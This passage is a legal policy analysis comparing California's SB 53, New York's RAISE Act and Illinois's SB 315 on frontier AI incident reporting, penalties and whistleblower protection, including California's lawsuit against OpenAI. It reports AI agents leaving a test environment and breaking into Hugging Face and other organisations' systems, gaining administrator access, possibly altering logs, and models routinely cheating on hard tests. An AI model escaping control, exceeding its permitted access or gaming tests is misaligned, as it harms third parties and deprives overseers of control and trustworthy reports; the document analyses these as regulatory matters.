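The incidents Anthropic disclosed at the end of July are harder to fit within the definition. After reviewing about 141,000 test logs, the company found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Guru told the hearing that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. By her account, the models had not broken out of anything and believed they were still in an exercise. The deception category would not apply without evidence that the models concealed their actions from Anthropic.

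### The same event in New York

New York's law was not in force in July 2026. If a similar intrusion happened in 2027 and involved a model with a connection to New York, the same definition would apply to the developer, and a New York court would have no obvious reason to read it more broadly.

New York's deadline might still lead to an earlier report. A developer that found altered logs might have a reasonable belief that the agents had used them to deceive its staff, even if it could not yet prove it. In California, it could say that it was still investigating. However, a reasonable belief about the facts would not resolve the legal dispute over what "materially increased" means.

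DIGIT could use regulation to explain what counts as a deceptive technique or to ask for notice of serious escapes that hurt nobody.

The June 2025 New York bill would probably have covered the intrusion without any regulation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. The term included a known case of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. It also included four kinds of event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm:

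- a frontier model autonomously behaving in a way that its user had not requested;
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to attack another company, so their conduct fits the item on autonomous behaviour. The failure of the isolated environment fits the item on controls. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, but the bill required neither a "material" increase nor proof of deception.

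This table compares the two definitions:

| Event | Critical safety incident (both laws as enacted) | Safety incident (June 2025 New York bill) |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government steals a powerful model's weights and hurts no one | No | Probably |
| An out-of-control model breaks one worker's wrist | Yes | Only if the event is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |
| A terrorist uses a model, against its terms of use, to make a chemical weapon that kills 12 people | Probably not | Probably, as unauthorised use |
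| Agents break out of a test and into Hugging Face | Disputed; Cal OES says no | Probably |

The enacted definition is broader in one respect, because it covers a single injury caused by loss of control even if the event is not evidence of a larger danger. The earlier bill covered much more theft and many more escapes without injury, which are the events most likely to give a warning before a disaster.

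### How high the threshold should be

A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable. METR has found that AI models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and Lindsay told the hearing that outside investigators were helping OpenAI examine billions of agent actions. If developers had to report every unexpected act, a small state office could miss a serious warning among thousands of trivial reports. An injury is also easier to identify than a change in risk, which matters when a large developer can face a penalty for failing to report.

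A lower threshold could also discourage testing, because a company has a reason to run easier or fewer tests if a failed one may lead to a state inquiry. Lindsay argued that the lesson of the Hugging Face incident was to test more safely, not to test less. Reporting also takes staff time when a company should be containing the problem.

Supporters of the current law can add that companies have disclosed important incidents voluntarily. Bauer-Kahan, who criticised the law for leaving "gaping holes", said at the same hearing that OpenAI's voluntary account would probably help the state more than a report under SB 53. This is also a criticism of how little the law requires a report to contain.

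The Hugging Face case showed the limits of voluntary disclosure. According to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted the outside investigators to an 18-day period ending on 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the public had not known about. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent, which gives companies a reason not to disclose.

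They object to the high threshold mainly because it produces reports when reports are least useful. If a model kills dozens of people, officials will hear about it without a reporting law. The deception category is supposed to give earlier warning, but a developer often cannot tell whether an event meets its conditions until someone has investigated. A report ought to start that investigation, but the current definition requires developers to know much of what it would find before they report.

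Too many reports are less of a concern when a report can be a few confidential sentences. Arnold and Llerena would require at least that much for stolen weights and loss of control, even when nobody is hurt, and would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI itself has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. State officials have proposed a wider definition and a 48-hour deadline.

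## What happens when a developer breaks the law

Both laws let the state's attorney general sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty, a sum that the company pays to the state without any criminal conviction. The same four kinds of breach can lead to a penalty in each state:

- failing to publish a required document or send it to the state, or producing one that does not comply;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or the company's compliance with its framework;
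- failing to report a critical safety incident as the law requires;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

A large developer must review its framework every year and keep for five years any information it redacts, but neither law sets a penalty for failing to do either. A developer that skipped the yearly review would risk a penalty only if its framework promised a yearly review, because it would then have broken its framework.

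A developer could owe a penalty even if no one is hurt, for example for releasing a harmless model without a transparency report. If its model caused hundreds of deaths, it would owe no penalty under either law as long as it had published its documents, told the truth, reported on time and followed its framework. It could still face lawsuits under other laws, which both acts leave in place. The New York State Senate text also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else caused the harm. This argument would not excuse a missing document, but it might persuade a court to treat the violation as less severe and set a lower penalty.

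### Smaller developers

If a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a frontier model, loses control of it and conceals the resulting death from both states, it has broken both laws. But neither state's attorney general can seek a penalty under those laws, because the start-up's revenue is too low.

California's Attorney General might instead sue the start-up under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices, and argue that breaking SB 53 is such a practice. The start-up could answer that the Legislature deliberately limited penalties to large companies and that a court should not undo that choice. Even if the state won, the penalties would be much smaller than those under SB 53.

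Under California's SB 53, an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, so smaller companies can face sanctions too.

### Five violations in each state

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, the amount depends on how severe the violation is. The table shows the most a large developer could owe for five violations.

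| Violation | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| It publishes no transparency report for a new model | $1 million | $1 million |
| It falsely says that outsiders tested the model for catastrophic risks | $1 million | $3 million |
| It skips a safeguard that its framework requires | $1 million | $3 million |
| It does not report a critical safety incident | $1 million | $3 million |
| It sends the state no summary of an internal-use assessment | $1 million | $3 million |
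| Total | $5 million | $13 million |

These totals depend on counting each breach as one violation. The New York total also depends on counting every violation after the first as "subsequent", even if the Attorney General includes all five in the same lawsuit. A court might instead apply the higher maximum only to violations that a company commits after a court has already found an earlier one. The New York total would then also be $5 million.

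Neither law specifies how to count violations. If each day without a transparency report were a separate violation, a report published 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. That reading seems less likely, at least in New York, where the Legislature set a daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to register but no daily penalty for failing to publish a report.

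Neither law prevents both states from penalising the same conduct, so the five breaches could cost a company $18 million in total if both courts imposed the maximum every time.

California's $5 million would be about 1 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and New York's $13 million would be about 2.6 percent. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the New York total would be 0.026 percent, or about what it takes in over two hours and 20 minutes. The penalties are smaller still relative to the money available to the leading developers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), an August report found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That half is about 14,000 times the New York total.

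### Whether these penalties deter

A company deciding whether to break a rule can compare the likely penalty with the cost of obeying. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue has finished a model that will bring in another $500 million a year. The developer's framework requires another month of work on safeguards before release, which would cost about $42 million in sales.

If the developer releases the model immediately and falsely claims to have followed its framework, it commits two violations. The maximum penalty for both is $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. Even if the developer were certain to be caught and pay the full $6 million, it would come out $36 million ahead. If it estimated its chance of being caught at one in four, the expected penalty would be $1.5 million.

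The penalties work better for duties that cost little to meet. A company that already writes a system card for each model can produce a compliant transparency report with little extra work, and few companies would risk $1 million and a public lawsuit to avoid it. But following a framework can mean delaying a release, which costs far more. New York's legislature had accepted higher penalties in its June 2025 bill.

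A developer that breaks the law may lose more than the penalty. A court's finding that it lied about safety could drive away customers, investors and employees, particularly if it sells to hospitals or banks. But a company with a much better product than its rivals may keep its customers anyway, and one that already has a poor reputation for safety has less to lose.

A lawsuit can also expose what happened inside a company. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial, the state could obtain test results and internal messages that neither law requires a developer to publish. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said that discovery in that case could produce a fuller account of the events. Myrow added that the public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial. A company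 with something to hide therefore has a reason to settle early, and doing so costs little because the penalties are so low.

The most persuasive reply is that a published framework or report can be evidence under other laws. If a company publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't implement it, a state can use the promise in a consumer protection case, where a court may be able to order the company to change its practices or give up profits. People injured by a model could also use the company's risk assessments to show that it knew of the danger. Damages after a disaster could be hundreds of times the penalties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the threat of damages does little to deter a company that doesn't expect a disaster to happen or to be traced to it.

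### Which employees California protects

Neither state routinely inspects developers, so officials may depend on employees to tell them about violations. SB 53 protects people who report a violation or a catastrophic danger with reasonable cause, but only if they qualify as a "covered employee". A confidentiality agreement cannot prevent such a report.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That clearly includes a researcher who tests models for their ability to help make weapons. It probably also includes a security engineer who guards model weights, because this part of SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Under that definition, a theft of weights can count even if it causes only property damage.

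The definition leaves out most of a company's staff. An engineer who works on a chatbot's design and happens to discover falsified safety tests is probably not covered. Contractors and outside evaluators are apparently not covered either, since the definition refers only to employees.

Other employees can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older provision that protects workers who report violations of law. It would protect the chatbot engineer for reporting that the company had published false test results. But it may not protect the engineer for reporting something dangerous but legal. Suppose the engineer learns that a new model gives expert help with nerve agents, and the company's framework allows its release anyway. A covered employee could report the danger to the Attorney General with protection under SB 53, but the engineer might have none, because the company may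 have broken no law. This could easily happen, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a safety standard.

The act also limits its protection of covered employees to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists and Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who reports a violation to Cal OES would have to rely on section 1102.5 for protection.

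Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The standard for using it is lower, and an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly. An officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing does not receive that disclosure.

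The rules for a retaliation case favour the employee. Suppose a safety researcher reports a violation to the Attorney General in March and her employer dismisses her in May. She must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her reasonable attorney's fees.

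The state cannot collect a penalty under SB 53 when a developer violates the act's whistleblower protections, because the civil penalties apply to a different part of the act. The employee has to sue, and she may be reluctant to do so if the company dominates the small field where she hopes to find her next job.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must give the governor and the Legislature a yearly report with anonymised totals from employees' reports. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law.

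### Tips in New York and elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. It leaves other legal protections in place, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general employment law. A safety researcher in New York might also be able to use a California employer's anonymous reporting channel, but SB 53 does not specify whether it covers employees in other states.

On 17 September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James nevertheless urged AI workers to tell the state about dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct, according to *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026). Workers can file confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. Confidentiality helps only as long as the employer cannot guess the source. If four people knew about a failed test,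 a question from the state about that test could put all four under suspicion.

When the California Attorney General's office announced a subpoena to OpenAI, it also asked anyone with information about that case or similar cybersecurity incidents to come forward (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). This request reaches people whom SB 53's employee protections do not cover, including customers, and companies such as Hugging Face that an AI agent has attacked.

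A state investigation can also put whistleblowers at risk. Alabama has demanded the names of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Investigators may want to interview people who warned the company, but employees may hesitate to put a concern in writing if they expect it to end up in a legal file. An anonymous reporting channel like the one SB 53 requires offers some protection, because the company would not have the names of the employees who used it.

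### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

No civil penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, over GPT-5.3-Codex or anything else.

California's main case against an AI developer over catastrophic or cyber risks relies on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is under SB 53, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and the Associated Press and Los Angeles Times accounts do not mention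 the act.

SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because a violation of it might count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the published descriptions of the complaint focus on unfair and misleading conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

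The complaint covers more than Hugging Face. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

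OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. According to Myrow, Pusateri also said OpenAI had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The choice of law has practical consequences:

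| | Penalty claim under SB 53 | Bonta's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation from each defendant |
| Order to change testing or monitoring | Not available under the act | Requested |
| Giving up profits from the conduct | Not available under the act | Requested |
| False statements | Must concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Can concern the safety of testing more generally |

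SB 53 carries far higher penalties, since one violation can cost as much as 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe a combined $400,000. They could owe much more if the court counted every misleading statement, or every person who relied on one, as a separate violation.

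The other remedies probably matter more to the state. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the lawsuit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, which SB 53 does not require.

An SB 53 claim would also have been harder to prove in some respects. The act sets no standard for isolating a test environment, so the state would have had to show that OpenAI broke a commitment in its own framework. Cal OES had already said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. A claim about false statements would have fit Bonta's allegations better, but OpenAI could have disputed whether each statement concerned catastrophic risk and relied on the act's defence for reasonable statements made in good faith. These difficulties do not show that OpenAI complied with SB 53. Bonta may have left the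 act out for tactical reasons, and he could still ask the court to let him add an SB 53 claim.

The investigation has also exposed a weakness in relying on subpoenas. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), quoting the complaint via CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. If Bonta's description is right, the state could not get detailed answers about the 80 incidents even after months of public attention and a formal demand. Checking a framework that no one had complained about would be even harder.

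Enforcement also requires people who can tell whether a company's account of a test is accurate. Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" even before SB 53 took effect, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

### New York's enforcement unit

The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. James announced the unit on 17 November 2026, the day after California sued OpenAI. Crowell & Moring report that it belongs to the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with its Bureau of Internet and Technology. The unit will also develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office.

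The New York attorney general's ASSET Unit appears to be the first state enforcement team in the country that deals only with AI, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In late November the office was still looking for lawyers to staff it. PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* reports that, besides frontier developers, the unit will police chatbot operators and other businesses whose use of AI may break state law, so it will have to divide its time between RAISE Act cases and many others.

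DIGIT will depend on the new unit to bring cases for the larger penalties, and the unit will depend on DIGIT to pass on incident reports and internal-use summaries. Without those, the unit will have to rely on published documents, tips and its own investigations.

The unit can use other laws too. New York's SHIELD Act requires businesses to take reasonable care of private data, and Mondaq reports that James's office also intends to use the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against hacking and other unauthorised access. If an AI agent broke into a New York hospital's records during a test, those laws might offer a more direct case than the RAISE Act, which might not require the developer to report the break-in. The Legal 500 notes that state attorneys general have generally relied on broader consumer protection laws when suing over AI. The unit's first case against a frontier developer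 could well rely on them too, particularly if it concerns events in 2026, before the RAISE Act's duties began.

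## How New York's bill was rewritten to match California's law

The law that New York's enforcement unit will apply differs greatly from the bill the state legislature passed. Both houses approved the bill on 12 June 2025, according to Plural's bill-tracking page *S 6953* (2025). It would have let the Attorney General sue a company for releasing a model that was too dangerous, even if the company had carefully documented its decision. A little over nine months later, an amendment replaced the bill's entire text.

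### The bill that the legislature passed

The June bill covered companies based on what they spent on training. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill applied only to companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Revenue did not matter, so a start-up with no customers that had spent $300 million on computing to train one frontier model would have had every duty in the bill.

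The bill measured cost by the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, rather than what the company actually paid, so which models it covered would depend on market prices. A chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations per second needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, a training run just over that threshold would cost about $139 million, and the bill would cover the model. If the price were $1.25 an hour, the run would cost about $87 million, too little for the model to be covered.

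A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if distilling it took more than $5 million of computing. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reports that legislators included this rule to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models this way. But a developer would have had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total. A company that only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have had no duties until its 17th.

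The bill focused mainly on "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. Such harm counted only if a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled it in one of two ways. Either the model contributed to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

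If someone else misused the model, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and, "in detail", its testing, and put senior staff in charge of compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, those offices could read the protocol with only the redactions federal law required. The developer also had to keep test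 records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* lists third-party audits among the bill's requirements. The New York State Senate's text of S6953-B, the version that passed, contains no such requirement. The closest provision is the rule on test records, which did not require a company to let anyone repeat the tests. The Senate amended the bill on 9 June, three days before the vote, so the article may describe an earlier version.

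### The ban on unreasonably risky deployment

The June bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk ...". It also required them to put appropriate safeguards against that risk in place before deployment.

Suppose tests show that a model gives novices reliable instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer can still release the model and comply with SB 53 if it reports the results accurately and follows its own framework, and that framework permits the release. Under the June bill, New York's Attorney General could have argued that the release itself was illegal and sought an injunction to stop the company from offering the model.

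The ban covered some unreleased models too. The bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, so a developer that ran an unreleased model throughout its own business would have been deploying it. But the definition excluded training, development and evaluation, so the ban probably would not have applied to the OpenAI test from which agents broke into Hugging Face.

Under the June bill, the developer judged whether a risk was reasonable, and the bill required no official approval or review period before release. The Attorney General could challenge the developer's judgement in court, usually after the release. An injunction might have stopped a release beforehand, but only if the Attorney General had learned of the danger in time, perhaps from an employee.

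The bill did not define "unreasonable". The public radio station WSHU (2025) reported that lobbyists for AI companies and the wider technology sector asked Governor Kathy Hochul to remove the ban because they considered it vague and a threat to innovation. Their complaint about vagueness had some merit. Two careful companies could disagree about whether to release a model that would speed up drug research but carried a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to 100 deaths. But courts routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, and the legislature could have listed factors for judges to consider instead of deleting the ban.

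Before the rewrite, New York's bill set penalties ten times as high as the present ones, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The hypothetical developer gains about $42 million in sales by skipping a month of safety work and lying about it. For those two violations, it could have owed $40 million in New York and $2 million in California. That would have cancelled the gain if the states were certain to catch the developer and courts imposed the maximum. Under the present laws, it could owe $6 million.

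### Lobbying and the governor's proposal

Hochul did not receive the bill for six months. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that, under a longstanding agreement in New York, lawmakers usually hold a bill until the governor asks for it. For controversial bills, that request can come as late as the end of the year. In 2023, Hochul waited until 22 December to request a bill banning non-compete agreements, which she then vetoed.

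The bill's opponents used the time to lobby. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York, according to Lapowsky. In December, a political fund called Leading the Future ran an advertisement attacking Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill who was running for Congress. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped finance the fund.

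Hochul also faced pressure from parents and consumer advocates who wanted stronger rules. Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. An anonymous source told Lapowsky that the political fund had "scared her". Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said campaign donations did not affect government decisions.

Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that Hochul asked the legislature to send her the bill on Monday 8 December, which gave her until 19 December to decide. Her proposed amendment struck the whole bill and replaced it with text almost word for word from SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) describes the same substitution, citing people who had reviewed the draft, and Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025)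 is based on a copy its reporters had seen. The draft removed the deployment ban, the distillation rule and the test based on computing costs, and capped every penalty at $1 million.

Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the state, publicly supported matching California. Its president, Julie Samuels, said that similar laws in both states would create a national standard. But Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the June bill's wording to SB 53's, so Hochul's draft matched California's law more closely than the group had asked.

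Bores and his co-sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted to build on California's law, and legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of it. At first there was little discussion of a compromise, and legislators understood the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Route Fifty reported that a veto looked likely unless Hochul compromised. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the draft and vetoing the bill. Large developers already had to comply with SB 53, so the draft would mainly have given New York the power to punish them itself.

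Hochul and the legislators reached a deal within days, using her draft as the base. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They also secured the requirement that frameworks describe "in detail" how a company "handles" risks, and a new office with broader authority than California's. The maximum penalty for repeat violations rose from $1 million in Hochul's draft to $3 million. The legislators did not win back the deployment ban or the test based on computing costs.

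### The signing and the chapter amendment

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

In her approval memorandum, the statement a governor issues when signing a bill, Hochul objected that the June text would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her as saying that she and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications", including standardised criteria for companies' frameworks and the 72-hour deadline. Although she called the changes clarifications, the agreement was to replace the whole text. She signed "on the basis of this agreement", according to the memorandum's closing lines, reproduced in Davis Wright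 Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

She signed the June version of the bill. New York governors often get changes through a chapter amendment, in which they sign a bill on condition that the legislature then amends it. The agreed revisions therefore had no legal force yet, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explained to clients after the signing.

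Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the chapter amendment on 8 January 2026. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amendment repealed the June text, inserted a new article under the same name and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, the 90th day after it became law. The deployment ban and the $30 million penalties therefore appear to have been in force for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. This probably made little difference to companies, which had known since December that both would be removed.

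The amendment removed the deployment ban, a change that Morrison Foerster leaves out. The firm lists only changes to the definition of a large developer, the penalties and the starting date, and describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, which makes the amendment sound smaller than it was. The June bill already let developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, though Berman and Oberfield credit Hochul with that clause.

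### What New York copied, kept and added

New York copied even the introduction to California's law. SB 53's first legislative finding begins, "California is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and New York's begins with the same sentence, with "New York" in place of "California". Both sets of findings list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the technology's benefits. New York left out California's whistleblower protections and the finding that such protections are important for transparency.

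In the table, "copied" means New York took the provision from SB 53, "kept" means the provision came from the June bill, and "added" means it was in neither.

| Subject | June 2025 New York bill | RAISE Act now | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Copied: frontier developers with over $500 million in group revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in group revenue |
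| Distilled models | Special rule for those costing over $5 million in computing | Copied: no special rule | No special rule |
| Deaths or serious injuries that define the gravest harm | 100 or more | Copied: more than 50 | More than 50 |
| Deployment that creates an unreasonable risk | Banned | Copied: no ban | No ban |
| Main safety document | Safety and security protocol | Copied: framework on ten matters. Kept: the words "in detail" | Framework on the same ten matters |
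| Officials' access to redacted passages | On request | Copied: no express right. Added: DIGIT may require companies to send it their frameworks | No express right |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | None | Copied: quarterly by default. Added: DIGIT must agree to another schedule | Quarterly by default |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | Kept: 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | Copied: $1 million for a first violation. Kept: a tripled maximum for later ones, now $3 million | $1 million per violation |
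| Injunction against a developer that breaks the safety rules | Available | Copied: no provision | No provision |
| Academic research | Exempt at accredited colleges and universities | Kept, but only for institutions in New York. Added: exemption for Empire AI | No exemption |
| Connection to the state | Model must be developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Kept | No such clause |
| Registration and fees | None | Added: disclosure statement and a share of the state's costs | None |
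| Power to make regulations | None | Added: broad power for DIGIT | Only to designate federal rules on incidents |
| Whistleblower protections | None | None: New York did not copy California's | For employees who work on these risks |

Some of the copied provisions are stricter than those they replaced. The threshold for deaths and serious injuries is lower, and a model that evades its developer's control now counts as a separate source of catastrophic risk. The current law also places some duties on smaller frontier developers, which had none under the June bill, though they face no civil penalties.

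The rule on false statements became broader too. Under the June bill, the state had to prove that a developer knew a statement was false or misleading, and the statement had to appear in a required document or concern one. The current rule has neither requirement, but it allows the good-faith defence.

Other wording copied from California narrows the law. The present definition requires the harm to arise from a single incident, while the June bill's definition of critical harm did not. If a model acting without human intervention stole $1 million from each of 1,000 companies in unconnected attacks, the losses might have counted together under the June bill. Under the present definition, each attack would probably be a separate incident, far below the $1 billion threshold.

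### What alignment was meant to achieve

Because the two laws have matching definitions and require nearly identical documents, a company can decide once whether a model is covered, then publish one framework and one transparency report for both states. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" and giving clearer expectations to companies that operate in more than one state.

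Supporters also wanted a common benchmark while there was no federal law. Two large states with the same rules would give other states a model and companies a reason to treat those rules as national. Hochul similarly wrote in a post on X, quoted by City & State, that New York was "setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation", and said the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI's harms.

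Critics feared that a common standard would be a low one. One source told Lapowsky that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor", but that Hochul's proposal would make it "suddenly become the ceiling".

Sparing companies duplicate paperwork is a good reason to use the same definitions and documents as California, but it doesn't explain why New York dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases or lowered its $30 million maximum penalty. The ban required no extra document, and a higher maximum penalty costs nothing to a company that obeys the law. New York could have kept both while adopting California's requirements for a framework and transparency report word for word.

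A defender of the rewrite could answer that the ban would still have made the two states' rules differ, since a release that complied with California's law might have been illegal in New York. Few companies would withhold a major model from New York alone, so New York's undefined standard could have governed releases across the country. The ban's supporters could agree and see this as an advantage.

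Consistency with California is a better reason for replacing the test based on computing costs with California's revenue test, since using the same size test in both states is simpler. However, City & State noted that many AI developers attract millions or billions in venture capital while earning little revenue, and that the original test would have covered more companies in countries such as China. A well-funded company with a dangerous model but little revenue now does not have to write a framework in either state.

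Hochul's complaint about specificity is fair when applied to the documents companies must write. The June bill required "reasonable protections and procedures", while the current law lists ten topics that a framework must cover. But developers still choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards, and the rewrite removed the only rule about how dangerous a deployed model could be.

The sponsors nevertheless described the result as a victory. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step". Their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists protections that go beyond California's, including the dedicated office, its power to write rules, the detailed safety plans, the faster incident reports and the $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations. The comparison with California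 is accurate, but that maximum is a tenth of what the sponsors' bill had originally allowed.

Whether New York's law is stronger than California's depends partly on the value of California's whistleblower protections, which New York lacks. DIGIT's power to write rules is probably the sponsors' most important gain. The office could use it to restore some of the June bill's requirements, such as officials' access to unredacted safety documents. But the power to require reports almost certainly does not let DIGIT restore the deployment ban or the higher penalties.

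### Illinois adds independent audits

Illinois adopted the same publish-and-report model in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the other two laws. It also requires independent audits, which California and New York do not. The Illinois law supports Bores's view that SB 53 would be a starting point for other states.

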